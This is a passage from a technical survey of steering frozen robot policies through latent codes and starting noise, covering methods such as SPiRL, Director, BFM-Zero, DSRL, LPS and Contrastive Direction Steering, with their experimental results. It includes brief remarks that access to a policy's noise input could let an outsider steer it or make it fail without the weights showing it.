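The standard SPiRL decoder doesn't receive the state, so the code is its only source of information about which actions to produce. As a result, the robot can't adjust to what happens while it carries out a sequence. Pertsch and colleagues also tried a decoder that receives the state, but the upper layer's training became less stable. *Robust Policy Learning via Offline Skill Diffusion* (2024) reimplemented SPiRL with sequences of 10 actions, codes of 32 numbers and a β of only 0.0005.

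A small β allows the latent space to hold many behaviours, which makes it harder to search. SPiRL therefore trains another network, the skill prior, to predict from the current state which codes the demonstrations used. If the gripper is holding a kettle, for instance, codes for lifting it become much more likely than codes for sweeping. The upper layer maximises the task reward minus α KL( π(z | s) ‖ p(z | s) ), where π is the upper layer's choice of code and p(z | s) is the skill prior. This penalty pulls the latent towards codes the demonstrations used in similar states, whereas Haarnoja and colleagues' Gaussian penalty pulls it towards zero in every state.

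Pertsch and colleagues tested SPiRL on a maze, on stacking blocks and on a simulated kitchen, where the data consisted of 400 human-controlled recordings. Each test task was longer than the tasks in the data or arranged differently. Upper layers that used the skills without the skill prior did not perform well, and neither did a policy with a prior over single actions. Access to useful skills was therefore not enough without guidance on when to use them.

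OPAL keeps its upper layer near familiar codes by training it only on recordings. The encoder labels each recorded stretch with a code, and the upper layer learns from these labels which codes lead to reward. As with PARROT, the agent is unlikely to find behaviour that is missing from the data.

### Goals as codes

A code can also describe a state for the lower layer to reach. If the lower layer is rewarded for approaching that state, changing the code changes the reward, so the layer earns less if it ignores the code.

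*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (2022) introduced an agent of this kind called Director. It learns a world model, a network that compresses images into latent states and predicts how those states will change. At fixed intervals, the upper layer chooses a latent state as the goal. The lower layer earns reward only for approaching that goal, not from the task.

Many points in such a latent space correspond to no real situation. Director therefore uses an autoencoder to compress latent states into short discrete codes. The upper layer picks a code, and a decoder turns it into a goal that resembles states from the agent's experience. In tests where the upper layer chose points in the latent space directly, its goals became uninterpretable and the agent failed in many of the environments.

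The world model can turn Director's goals back into images, so people can inspect them. In the video game Pong, the upper layer chose goal images that showed a higher score, and the lower layer had to work out how to score. The lower layer often had no time to reach one goal before the next arrived, so the goals were often wrong as predictions of where the agent would be.

Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, had already treated goals as labels for the behaviour they trigger, whether or not the agent arrives. They asked how much reward an agent loses when its goals leave out some detail of the state. Let Ψ(s, g) be the action that the lower layer takes in state s when given goal g. Suppose that for every state and every action a, some goal makes the lower layer take an action with nearly the same effect. The two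 distributions of next states may differ by at most ε in total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Then

loss ≤ 2γ R_max ε / (1 − γ)²

The loss is the gap in expected return between the best policy and the best upper layer using these goals, taken at the starting state where the gap is largest. R_max is the largest possible reward in absolute value. If the lower layer is invertible, ε and the loss are both zero, which agrees with Haarnoja and colleagues' argument. But the theorem's condition is weaker than invertibility, because the goals need to reproduce only the effects of actions.

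The bound is loose in practice. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the coefficient of ε is 19,800. Two policies can differ in return by at most 200, so the bound is useful only when ε is below about 0.01. If each goal lasts ten steps, the coefficient falls to about 2,070 and the bound is useful for ε up to about 0.1, but the condition must then hold for every possible ten-step behaviour, not just every action.

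Nachum and colleagues turned the theory into a training objective for the goal representation. They tested the learned representation on a simulated ant that had to walk through a U-shaped corridor, push blocks or cross a chasm. It recovered the ant's position in the corridor without labels, even when a coarse overhead image replaced the coordinates. Outside the simplest environments, only their method approached the performance of an agent that used the true position as its goal space. When the task was to push a block through the corridor, the representation became more sensitive to the block's position than to the ant's.

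### Humanoid robots driven by codes

*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used latent codes to control the whole body of a real humanoid, the Unitree G1. It trained a policy in which every code stands for a reward function. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) had earlier applied the method to a simulated humanoid, and *BFM-Zero* adapted it.

Their system learns a function φ that turns each state into a vector, and a code z defines the reward r(s) = φ(s)ᵀz. Training samples many codes and improves the policy on each code's reward. The lower layer responds to the code for the same reason as in Director, but a code can express any preference over states that φ captures, not only a single destination.

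This design lets people calculate a code instead of searching for one. A companion network B maps states to vectors. The code for a pose is B applied to that pose, and the code for a new reward r is the average of B(s)r(s) over stored states. For a moving target, the code is the sum of B over the next few frames. Training also keeps the movements natural by rewarding resemblance to 40 motion-capture recordings, each several minutes long, and it penalises actions that could damage the robot. These measures restrict what the lower layer does with a code, not which codes the upper layer can choose.

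The calculated code sometimes performs poorly. Li and colleagues found that the version for the real robot was 2.5% worse at following motions, 10.7% worse at reaching poses and 25.9% worse at maximising rewards than an idealised version with complete information and fixed physics. For one movement reward, the calculation gave different codes depending on which stored states it sampled, and a few of them performed very badly.

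A better code can exist even when the calculated one fails. The researchers fixed a 4 kg weight to the robot's torso and commanded it to stand on one leg. With the calculated code, it lost its balance and hit something within five seconds. They then searched the latent space and found a code that kept the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds, with no change to its network weights. The behaviour was therefore in the reachable set described in the first section, even though the calculated code did not produce it.

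*SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trained a humanoid policy to follow recorded movements. An encoder compresses the next stretch of a movement into a code and rounds each number in the code to one of a fixed set of levels. The control network receives this code and readings from the robot's own body, and earns reward for matching the movement. It never receives the movement itself, so it has to use the code. Further training terms give the same movement a similar code whether it comes from robot data, a human body or a virtual-reality headset. Training used 611 hours of motion capture, and the largest network had 42 million parameters.

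They then used a vision-language-action model as the upper layer. It learned from recordings of people controlling the robot remotely, so it imitates codes that the lower layer has already carried out successfully. It succeeded in 75% of attempts on average across five tasks that combined walking with handling objects. On three of these, Luo and colleagues also trained it to output explicit body poses in place of codes:

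| Task | Success with codes | Success with poses |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a carrot | 75% | 60% |
| Open a bin with a foot pedal | 70% | 20% |
| Put a can in the bin | 60% | 0% |
| Average | 68% | 27% |

They attribute the gap to the code being compact and easier to learn, and report that the poses led to jerky movement. Each figure comes from only 10 to 20 attempts, but the difference on the two bin tasks is large. The code gave the upper layer better control here, even though people can read a list of joint positions more easily.

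### Blending reward functions

The reward components in BFM-Zero are learned features with no names. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) uses components that people wrote. The upper layer chooses a set of weights, and the lower layer maximises the weighted sum of the component rewards for up to 128 steps. An earlier method let the upper layer pick only one component at a time.

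Their motivation was a formula that splits an agent's total regret into two parts. Regret is the reward the agent misses compared with the best policy. One part comes from the time the upper layer takes to learn. The other is the number of steps multiplied by the gap between the best policy overall and the best policy the upper layer can express. Learning reduces the first part, but the second grows for as long as the agent runs. Blending rewards gives the upper layer more behaviours to choose from, which can narrow the gap.

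They tested the method on NetHack, a dungeon game with very long episodes, using five rewards: exploring the map, returning to an earlier level, improving armour, eating and gaining experience. Over 40 billion steps and five random seeds, it explored more of the dungeon than the one-at-a-time method and two versions of a standard algorithm without a hierarchy. It found the entrance to one side branch about twice as often as the next best agent. It was slower at first and overtook the other agents only after about 5 billion steps. Klissarov and colleagues describe hierarchical agents as typically making the opposite trade-off, giving up some final performance to learn from less data.

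Matthews and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy helps by improving exploration. Long-range planning doesn't seem to explain the gain, because an upper layer with a discount factor close to 0.99 still beat a non-hierarchical agent with a discount factor of 0.9995. With the lower discount factor, rewards more than a few hundred steps away count for almost nothing. Matthews and colleagues also found that a coarse grid of weights worked better than continuous weights, even though it allows fewer behaviours.

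Both layers learned at the same time in these experiments. The lower layer therefore trained on the weights that the upper layer was choosing, which kept the two matched. But the lower layer was never frozen, so the upper layer's latent-action problem kept changing.

### Latent subgoals without a learned lower policy

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) keeps the latent goal but replaces both policies with search. An upper planner searches over sequences of "macro-actions", codes of four numbers that each summarise a stretch of robot movements. A long-range world model predicts the latent states that would follow, and the first of these becomes the subgoal. A lower planner uses a short-range world model to search for arm movements that lead to the subgoal. Both planners replan after each step.

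Given only an image of the finished task, the system used a real Franka robot arm to pick up a cup and put it in the right place in 70% of 50 attempts, while a single-level planner with the same short-range model never succeeded. With a box, the rates were 60% and 0%. The single-level planner looks for movements that make the scene look more like the goal image, but picking something up temporarily makes it look less like that image. Subgoals break the task into stages that the arm can complete by moving steadily closer to each subgoal.

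This success is evidence for latent subgoals, but not for the training methods described above, because no lower policy had to learn what a code means. The lower planner can pursue any subgoal that its world model predicts it can approach. The upper planner still has to avoid unfamiliar codes, since the long-range model is reliable only for macro-actions like those in its training data. So the designers limited the search to the range that each number in a code took during training.

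Compression also made a large difference. In the hardest simulated mazes, planning with macro-actions succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 37% when the upper planner chose every individual movement. On the real arm, most failures were near misses or errors in judging depth, which suggests the subgoals sometimes lacked the detail needed for precise movements.

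## How well can starting noise steer a robot policy that is left unchanged?

Starting noise can steer a frozen robot policy very well if the policy can already produce useful actions and the robot can practise the task. Results vary much more when the upper layer has to learn from recordings alone.

The skill codes in the previous section worked because designers trained the lower layer to respond to them, but nobody trains a diffusion policy to respond to its starting noise in a useful way. The policy needs the noise because demonstrators act differently in the same situation, and it can't imitate that variety without randomness.

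### How noise becomes an action chunk

To train a diffusion policy, engineers add random noise to action chunks from demonstrations and train a network to predict that noise from the noisy chunk and the robot's state. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Each step has the form

xₜ₋₁ = αₜ(xₜ − βₜ ε(xₜ, s)) + σₜηₜ

Here ε is the network's prediction of the noise, αₜ and βₜ are fixed coefficients, and ηₜ is fresh Gaussian noise. The process begins with the starting noise x_T and ends with the action chunk x₀.

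If σₜ is above zero, new randomness enters at every step, so, as *OGPO* (2026) points out, the starting noise fixes only a probability distribution over chunks. Setting σₜ to zero gives DDIM sampling, in which the same state and starting noise always produce the same chunk. The policy is then a function a = f(s, z), where z is the starting noise, and the latent-action problem from the first section applies exactly.

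Flow policies are deterministic in the same way. Training mixes noise z with a demonstrated chunk a to get x = (1 − τ)z + τa, where τ runs from 0 to 1. The network learns to predict the velocity from noise to chunk, a − z. To act, the policy starts at z and follows the predicted velocity for a few steps.

Take the cart at the fork again, with a = 1 for a right turn and a = −1 for a left turn. A given mixture x could have come from either turn, so the best prediction is an average. For a perfectly trained network it is

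v(x, τ) = (m − x) / (1 − τ), with m = tanh(τx / (1 − τ)²)

where m is the average demonstrated action, weighted by how likely each turn is to have produced x. Starting from z = 0.4 and taking four equal steps, x goes to 0.30, 0.24, 0.35 and finally 1.00, so the cart turns right. Starting from −0.4 gives the mirror image, and the cart turns left.

The sign of the noise therefore decides which way the cart goes, although nobody designed it to. The policy reproduces the drivers' even split only if z comes from the Gaussian prior. A controller can send the cart right every time by always picking a positive z. But it cannot produce a = 3, because this lower layer behaves almost exactly like the a = sign(z) example in the first section.

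### The DSRL algorithm

Wagenmaker and colleagues call their method diffusion steering via reinforcement learning, or DSRL. The upper layer is a small network that chooses z. The full version also trains two critics, which are networks that estimate future return. The action critic, Q_A(s, a), scores actions, and the noise critic, Q_Z(s, z), scores starting noise. Training goes as follows:

1. Run the frozen policy with ordinary Gaussian noise for a while, and store each state, action, reward and next state.
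2. Update the action critic. Its target for a stored step is r + γQ_A(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the lower layer would produce in the next state with the upper layer's current choice of noise.
3. Update the noise critic. Take a stored state, draw z from the Gaussian, run the lower layer to get f(s, z), and train Q_Z(s, z) to match Q_A(s, f(s, z)).
4. Update the upper layer so that it chooses noise with a higher Q_Z.
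5. Let the upper layer choose z for the robot's current state, carry out the resulting action, store what happened, and return to step 2.

If the policy produces action chunks, DSRL treats each chunk as one action.

Step 3 uses noise aliasing, in which different starting noise gives nearly the same action. In the cart example, z = 1.4 also ends at 1.00. Suppose the cart tries z = 0.4, turns right and earns a reward. The action critic learns to give turning right a high value, and step 3 then gives z = 1.4 the same value, although the cart has never tried it. A critic trained only on noise would have to learn the value of each z separately. On Square, a simulated manipulation task, a simpler version of DSRL with only a noise critic needed about twice as many samples.

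The action critic also lets DSRL learn from recordings, which contain actions but no noise. Adding human demonstrations to the stored data roughly halved the practice needed on two simulated tasks.

The upper layer could in principle learn from the action critic alone, but the error signal would then have to pass back through every denoising step, which requires access to the policy's weights and is numerically unstable. With the noise critic, DSRL only needs to run the lower layer forwards.

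Wagenmaker and colleagues also restrict each number in z to between −b and b, with b usually between 1 and 3 when the robot can practise. This limit serves the same purpose as Wang and colleagues' penalty on large latents.

### Results when the robot can practise

Wagenmaker and colleagues tested DSRL on a single-task diffusion policy they trained on 10 human demonstrations and on π0, a generalist policy with 3.3 billion parameters. The reward depended only on whether the robot succeeded.

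| Task | Lower layer | Practice | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube in a bowl (Franka arm) | Single-task policy | About 40 episodes | 2/10 | 9/10 |
| Turn on a toaster (Franka arm) | π0 | 80 episodes | 5/20 | 18/20 |
| Put a spoon on a plate (Franka arm) | π0 | 65 episodes | 15/20 | 19/20 |
| Put cream cheese in a tray (Libero simulator) | π0 | About 10,000 steps | About 20% | About 100% |

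The improvement on the spoon task could easily be chance with so few trials, but the improvements on the cube and toaster tasks are too large to be chance. RLPD, an established reinforcement learning method, started from the same 10 demonstrations on the cube task and never succeeded in 10 attempts, even when a person had corrected the robot during training. DSRL also improved a policy trained on more than 60,000 varied demonstrations. It did so on three tasks with a different arm, after 100 to 150 episodes on each.

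Steering made the policy reliable on the Libero task, even though that copy of π0 had not been fine-tuned on it. Two other methods that leave π0 unchanged barely helped. One adds learned corrections to π0's actions, and the other uses a critic to choose among π0's actions.

All the experiments in the table used the simpler version of DSRL, which has no action critic. They are evidence for steering through noise, but the evidence for exploiting noise aliasing comes from simulations, where DSRL used the action critic on all but one task. Across four manipulation tasks and three simulated bodies, five other methods for training diffusion policies needed at least 5 to 10 times as many samples as DSRL.

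The upper layer also could not choose each of π0's noise values separately. In simulation, π0 turns 1,600 random numbers into a chunk of 50 actions, with 32 numbers for each action. Wagenmaker and colleagues found 1,600 numbers too many to learn directly, so the upper layer chose 32 and repeated them for every action in the chunk. This was enough on their tasks, but DSRL has helped some larger models much less. In *LoRN*, Liu, Anwar and colleagues (2026) measured an average gain from DSRL of only 7.1 percentage points on three models that predict video along with actions.

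### Results from recordings alone

Wagenmaker and colleagues also tested DSRL without any practice. They trained a flow policy to imitate a set of recordings, froze it, and trained the upper layer on the same recordings with rewards attached. The table gives average success rates on ten simulated tasks from the OGBench benchmark, along with the best score among ten other methods.

| Task | Flow policy alone | With DSRL | Best other method |
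|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze | 0% | 40% | 91% |
| Ant, giant maze | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 0% | 34% | 69% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 0% | 10% | 7% |
| Ant moving a ball | 0% | 28% | 39% |
| One cube | 3% | 93% | 97% |
| Two cubes | 0% | 53% | 36% |
| Scene with several objects | 0% | 88% | 76% |
| 3×3 puzzle | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| 4×4 puzzle | 0% | 37% | 26% |

DSRL had the best average on four tasks, but stayed at zero on two and reached only 10% on a third. Its results also varied a lot between the four training runs, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points on the large ant maze. The comparison slightly favours DSRL, which used ten critics while the other methods used two.

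The flow policy's own success rate did not predict how well steering would work. It was 0% on the object scene, where DSRL reached 88%, and also 0% on the 3×3 puzzle, where DSRL failed completely. Presumably the policy could already do parts of the object task, such as moving one item, and the upper layer learned which part to select at each moment.

### What makes a policy steerable

Steering requires a lower layer that can produce useful alternatives. To find which features make this possible, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained several versions of a policy for Can, a simulated task in which a robot arm moves a can.

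DSRL steered policy networks of every width tested. Learning was faster with layers 1,024 units wide than with 512, although both networks performed equally well at first. One suggested explanation is that the larger network may have captured more varied behaviour. DSRL also worked about equally well whether the policy had been trained for 3,000, 6,000 or 9,000 passes through the data, so any overfitting did not prevent steering.

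Wagenmaker and colleagues varied data quality by training separate policies on demonstrations from experienced, adequate and inexperienced operators. Only the policy trained on inexperienced operators' data slowed DSRL down. With that policy, DSRL soon reached the same success rate as with the other policies, but took slightly longer to complete the task. They conclude that DSRL can succeed with a poor policy as long as the policy already shows some task-solving behaviour. They offer no way to measure in advance whether a policy shows enough. All these tests also used a single, fairly easy task.

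A follow-up gives a more precise condition. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, ask whether a policy covers the demonstrator's actions, meaning that for some constant c > 0, every state and every action satisfy

π(a | s) ≥ c · π_demo(a | s)

With c = 0.1, the policy may need ten times as many tries as the demonstrator to produce a particular useful action. Ordinary imitation can miss an action entirely. If a person uses a certain grasp one time in ten, there is about a 35% chance that ten demonstrations won't include it, and a policy that copies those demonstrations exactly will then never use it.

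Their remedy is to make the policy's actions more varied where the data leave the demonstrator's behaviour uncertain. They train many small predictors on resampled versions of the data, and where the predictors disagree, they add more noise to the demonstrated actions before training the policy. On seven simulated kitchen tasks, DSRL learned efficiently with policies trained this way and failed with ordinary ones. Before steering, the two kinds succeeded about equally often, 12.3% and 11.4% of the time. Whether a policy can be steered therefore depends on the alternative actions it can produce, which may not be clear from its success rate.

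### Sending gradients through the lower layer

DSRL's noise critic approximates the action critic, and the upper layer uses the noise critic's slope to adjust z. A critic can have accurate values but a misleading slope. For example, an error of 0.01 sin(1000z) changes the value by at most 0.01 but can change the slope by as much as 10.

Im, Kolobov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies*, therefore removed the noise critic. Their method, LPS, trains the upper layer π(s) to maximise Q_A(s, f(s, π(s))) directly. By the chain rule, the effect of a small change in the noise is

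∂Q_A/∂z = ∂Q_A/∂a · ∂f/∂z

The second factor comes from differentiating the lower layer, so LPS needs access to that layer's weights. To make the calculation fast and stable, LPS uses a flow policy that goes from noise to action in one step. Sending gradients through ten steps worked less well, and forcing an ordinary flow policy to take a single step worked worst.

LPS is still subject to some effects of aliasing. In the cart example, f is almost flat except near z = 0, so the gradient at z = −0.4 is close to zero, even though a slightly positive z would send the cart the other way.

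LPS also fixes the length of the latent. A Gaussian sample with d numbers usually has a length close to √d, which is about 5.9 for the 35 numbers in each of the robot's action chunks. Im and colleagues rescale every latent to a length of exactly √d, both when training the lower layer and when steering it. Without this restriction, the upper layer chose larger and larger latents that the lower layer had rarely or never received.

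They compared LPS with their own version of DSRL on a real Franka arm, using 50 demonstrations per task and no practice. In both methods, the lower layer kept training alongside the upper layer, but only to imitate the demonstrations, so the reward never changed its weights. The figures below are successes out of 20 attempts. The imitation column gives results for the one-step policy that LPS steers, without an upper layer.

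| Task | Imitation | DSRL | LPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an eggplant in a bin | 5 | 13 | 16 |
| Pick and place carrots | 12 | 13 | 17 |
| Plug in a bulb | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Refill tape | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total out of 80 | 23 | 28 | 45 |

LPS did best on every task, though it still failed most attempts at the two precise ones. DSRL's multi-step lower layer succeeded 25 times out of 80 without steering, so a better starting policy does not explain LPS's advantage. Im and colleagues report that the one-step design also cut the time to compute an action from 13.3 to 5.2 milliseconds.

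In simulation, LPS and DSRL were much closer. On OGBench, LPS scored 64% with two cubes and DSRL scored 56%, but they tied on the object scene (96%), the 3×3 puzzle (100%) and the 4×4 puzzle (27%). Fixing the latent's length mattered far more than how the upper layer got its gradient. With unrestricted Gaussian latents, DSRL scored zero on all five groups of tasks, and LPS scored zero on three and no more than 14% on the others.

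In the earlier table, the original DSRL scored zero on the 3×3 puzzle. Im and colleagues' version solved it every time, using a simpler reward, training on action chunks and keeping the latent's length fixed. So the original score is not good evidence that noise steering cannot solve the puzzle.

### Access to the noise is enough

DSRL does not need the lower layer's weights, so Wagenmaker and colleagues could run π0 on a remote server in their real-world experiments and train the upper layer on a local graphics card with 8 GB of memory. Fully retraining π0 takes about 70 GB. The same kind of remote access would let an outsider with similarly modest hardware steer a policy towards whatever they chose to reward, within the limits of what the policy can produce.

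Redirecting a policy may not require a trained upper layer. Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, searched for a single noise vector to use at every step in place of fresh random noise. They found one that beat random noise on 46 of 51 tasks. To help a real robot arm pick up a block, they tried six vectors for 25 episodes each, which took about half an hour. In 50 new attempts, the best vector raised success from 80% to 98%.

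The same search found a noise vector with which the robot succeeded in only 2 of 50 attempts. Anyone able to fix the noise at that value could make the robot fail almost every time, and someone inspecting the policy's weights would find nothing wrong.

Starting noise can also make a policy behave in ways its demonstrators never showed. In a simulated obstacle course, Patil and colleagues tried 300 fixed noise vectors and found a few that took the robot along a route absent from the demonstrations. Reviewing the training data would not have revealed this ability, which matters for the later question of whether staying near that data is safe.

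An upper layer can act on newer information than the lower layer has. π0 uses about two thirds of its computing time to interpret images and language, and needs the starting noise only after that. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (Zhu, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) takes advantage of this delay in robots that compute their next chunk while still carrying out the current one. Ordinary DSRL failed in this setting because the state it observed was out of date by the time the robot acted. When the upper layer was also given a later observation and the list of actions already under way, it improved a real two-armed robot's performance on three tasks.

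Steering a policy through its starting noise requires an interface that accepts noise from outside. A company that offers a robot policy online could draw the noise on its own server and return only the actions, which would prevent users from steering the policy this way. But the company, or anyone who gained control of the server, could still do so.

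## When does steering through noise fail?

Steering through noise fails when any one of four conditions is not met. The lower layer must be able to produce the needed action (support). Changing the noise must change the action enough to matter (sensitivity). The noise must have a magnitude at which the lower layer produces sensible actions (scale). The upper layer must choose few enough numbers that it can learn which choices help (dimension).

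### Support

A generalist policy often reaches for a familiar object instead of the one in its instructions. In *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies*, Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026) instructed π0.5 to pick up the butter at the front of a simulated scene. They ran it from 32 different starting noises, and it picked up something else every time. Yet the policy grasps and places household objects competently in other scenes.

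Their method, Contrastive Direction Steering (CDS), leaves the starting noise random. It adds an offset to the network's internal representation of the action chunk at every denoising step. They describe the result as a reweighting of the policy's own actions:

p_steered(a) = p(a) · f(a)

log f(a) = −∫₀¹ [∇·(p_τ Δv_τ) / p_τ](x_τ) dτ

Here p(a) is the frozen policy's probability density for chunk a in the current situation, and Δv_τ is the change that the offset makes to the predicted velocity. Time τ runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (the finished chunk). The density of unsteered, partly finished chunks at time τ is p_τ, and x_τ is the steered path that ends at a. The divergence ∇·(p_τ Δv_τ) is the rate at which Δv_τ carries probability away from a point, so f is large where steering collects probability. Because f is finite, a set of chunks with zero probability before steering still has zero probability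 after it. Gökmen and colleagues conclude that steering only reuses motions the policy already has.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the rule about zero probability excludes very little. The proof assumes a continuous flow, which is invertible, and Gaussian noise gives every latent value positive density. The reweighting can also be large enough to replace one set of actions with another. When Gökmen and colleagues checked the formula on 48 chunks from π0.5, the median change in log-density was about 1,675, which is a factor of roughly 10⁷²⁷.

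The practical limit is therefore how extreme the noise must be. For 205 moments at which π0.5 was failing, Gökmen and colleagues estimated the chance that random noise would bring the gripper within 2 cm of where it should go next. The median was about 10⁻²². They then used gradients to search for suitable noise at 83 moments where CDS had worked, and found it every time within 100 steps. This noise had a median length of 37.7, while a typical Gaussian sample of the same dimension has a length of 17.9. For practical purposes, these actions lie outside the policy's support, even though some noise can produce them.

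A policy that fails every trial may still be likely enough to produce the right behaviour for steering to work. Liu and colleagues tested GR00T N1.7, a generalist policy from Nvidia, on a real two-armed robot, where it failed all ten attempts to put a cube in a bowl and all ten to put a marker in a cup. With an upper layer trained only in simulation, it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts with the cube and 4 of 10 with the marker. In simulation, the unsteered policy had succeeded 19.2% of the time with the cube and 3.8% with the marker, so the behaviour was uncommon but far more likely than one in 10²².

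Adding an offset to a policy's internal representation can also produce motions absent from its demonstrations. Gökmen and colleagues found that their training procedure could learn offsets that produced motions absent from the demonstrated chunks, so they added a penalty against such offsets. In the simpler version of CDS, the gripper's planned path was 14.0 times as rough as the unsteered path without the penalty, and still 5.8 times as rough with it. "Reweighting" accurately describes the mathematics, but it does not guarantee that the movement will look familiar.

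### Sensitivity

For a small change δ in the starting noise, the chunk changes by

Δa = Ψ₀ δ

where Ψ₀ is the matrix of derivatives of the finished chunk with respect to the noise. The change-of-variables formula for invertible policies gives the average stretch of this map without computing every derivative:

g = (density of the noise / density of the chunk)^(1/n)

For π0.5 on the LIBERO simulator, a chunk has n = 320 numbers. The log-density of a typical noise sample is about −454 and that of the resulting chunk is about 1,715, so g = exp(−2,169 / 320), or about 0.001. A unit change in the noise therefore moves the chunk by about 0.001 per dimension, in the policy's own action units. This is close to the sensitivity of the cart in the first section whose lower layer was a = 1 + 0.001z. Since g is an average, the noise may have much more influence along a few directions, but those directions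 depend on the scene and on the noise already drawn.

The map from noise to actions is this flat because the policy puts nearly all its probability on a small set of similar action chunks, and every denoising step pulls stray samples back towards them.

A push during denoising avoids most of this pull. Suppose every recorded driver moved the cart exactly 1 cm, so a perfectly trained flow policy predicts the velocity (1 − x) / (1 − τ). With four equal steps, a start at z = 0.4 passes through 0.55, 0.70 and 0.85 and ends at 1. A start at −2 also ends at 1, so the noise has no effect at all. Now add 1 to the velocity at every step. From z = 0.4, the cart's action passes through 0.80, 1.12 and 1.31 and ends at 1.25. The policy has cancelled the first three pushes, but no later step remains to cancel the last one. The general formula has the same structure:

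Δa = ∫₀¹ Ψ_τ Δv_τ dτ

Ψ_τ measures how strongly a change at time τ affects the finished chunk. It is small at the start and approaches the identity at the end, where a change moves the action directly. In a two-dimensional toy policy, Gökmen and colleagues found that most of the steered movement happened in the last quarter of denoising.

CDS requires offsets whose effects on the gripper's movement are known. It learns 64 of them from existing demonstrations, without rewards or labels. Training adds each offset in many scenes and with many noise draws, then adjusts the offsets so that each has a consistent effect across scenes and differs from the others. The researchers then measure how far each one moves the gripper. While the robot runs, a person or a vision-language model supplies a target position, and the program takes two gradient steps on the strengths of the 64 offsets to bring the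 gripper closer to it. Random offsets of the same size moved the gripper by 2.8 mm, compared with 21 to 30 mm for learned ones, and did not improve success.

The table compares CDS with two ways of choosing the noise from the same target. Flow reversal steering runs the policy backwards from a rough movement towards the target to recover a starting noise. Flow Control writes the target's direction directly into the noise. LIBERO Hard-62 contains 62 tasks on which π0.5 succeeds at most 40% of the time, and RoboLab-120 contains 120 simulated tabletop tasks.

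| Method | LIBERO Hard-62 | RoboLab-120 | Real Franka arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 5.3% | 26.4% | 32% |
| Flow reversal steering | 7.2% | 27.2% | 45% |
| Flow Control | 7.3% | 20.0% | Not tested |
| Moving straight to the target | 16.7% | 17.9% | Not tested |
| CDS | 20.6% | 33.1% | 79% |

The Franka scores come from 41 to 47 trials per method and count a partial success as half. An author who knew which method had run judged each trial. If only full successes count, the scores are 28%, 34% and 67%.

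Much of the gain on Hard-62 comes from knowing where the target is. A simple controller that moved the gripper straight to the target and then handed control back to π0.5 reached 16.7%. But on RoboLab-120, the same controller did worse than the policy alone, because moving in a straight line makes no use of what the policy has learned about approaching objects and avoiding obstacles. The simulated tests used exact positions from the simulator. With positions from a vision-language model, CDS reached 17.1% on Hard-62, compared with 20.3% with exact positions in the same test.

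Neither noise method in the table learns from rewards, so the comparison does not show how well DSRL would have done with practice. A more direct test used 100 gradient steps to search for good noise at every call. This reached 15.6% on Hard-62, close to the 19.9% for CDS in the same comparison. But each call took 9.82 seconds instead of 0.52, and each new moment needed its own search. A noise change transferred from one scene to another moved the gripper by nearly the same amount and in nearly the same direction in 35.5% of cases, compared with 99.1% for CDS. In the first section's terms, the noise gave controllability but not calibration, at least at the moments the researchers selected.

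CDS can reduce a policy's success rate when the usual action is still correct after the scene or instructions change. With reworded instructions, steering lowered π0.5's success rate from 96.4% to 84.1%, whereas it raised the rate from 26.6% to 45.6% when objects changed position. An operator would therefore need to know when the policy is going wrong before switching the steering on.

Low sensitivity comes more from narrow training data than from noise steering itself. In the toy policy, demonstrators always reached for the nearer of two objects, with a spread of 0.4 cm, and Gökmen and colleagues tried to steer the policy to the farther one. A long search over unrestricted noise succeeded 89.7% of the time, but a shorter search, limited to noise vectors whose lengths cover 99.9999% of Gaussian samples, succeeded only 7.0% of the time. When they widened the demonstrators' spread to 2.7 cm,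 noise search succeeded every time.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *From Noise to Control*, describe what looks like the opposite problem: small changes in the noise cause large, unpredictable jumps in the robot's path. The cart at the fork has both problems, since its action barely changes with z except for a jump at zero. A policy trained on several distinct strategies can be flat within each strategy and steep at the borders between them, and both the flat regions and the steep borders make gradient search difficult. π0.5 is nearly deterministic in a given scene, so Gökmen and colleagues mostly observed the flat part, whereas Zhang and colleagues deliberately collected demonstrations with many strategies.

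### Scale

A sample of Gaussian noise with N values has a length of about √N, which varies between samples by a fraction of about 1/√(2N). The variation is 13% for a small diffusion policy with 28 noise values, but only 0.1% for a model with 506,880, so the larger model has in effect trained on noise of a single length.

The model with 506,880 video noise values is Cosmos3-Edge, a world-action model, which generates a video of the near future together with the robot's actions. Liu and colleagues multiplied random noise by different factors and recorded how often the robot succeeded. Cosmos3-Edge failed outside the range from 0.95 to 1.05 times the typical length. DreamZero-14B, another world-action model, kept working from 0.1 to 1.2 and had failed by 1.5. Each result comes from one task, with 100 episodes per factor. DreamZero-14B's video noise has 112,640 values, and its length also varies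 by only about 0.2%, so training on a narrow range of lengths does not explain the difference. Engineers therefore have to measure the usable range for each model.

A diffusion policy learns to turn noise into actions like the demonstrators', but only for the kind of noise it was trained on, so other noise may not give a familiar action. DSRL limits each noise value to between −b and b, but this does not keep the noise vector near its typical length. A vector whose values are all 1.5 is 1.5 times the typical length, and one whose values are all near zero has almost no length. When Liu and colleagues used DSRL's way of choosing noise on Cosmos3-Edge's video input, the noise had 0.003 times the typical length and the robot never succeeded. The policy sees almost no noise that short in training, because in high dimensions almost no Gaussian samples fall near zero, even though the density is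 highest there.

Their method, Low-Rank Noise Steering (LoRN), builds the noise so that its length stays about right:

z = √(1 − s²) ε + s√N d

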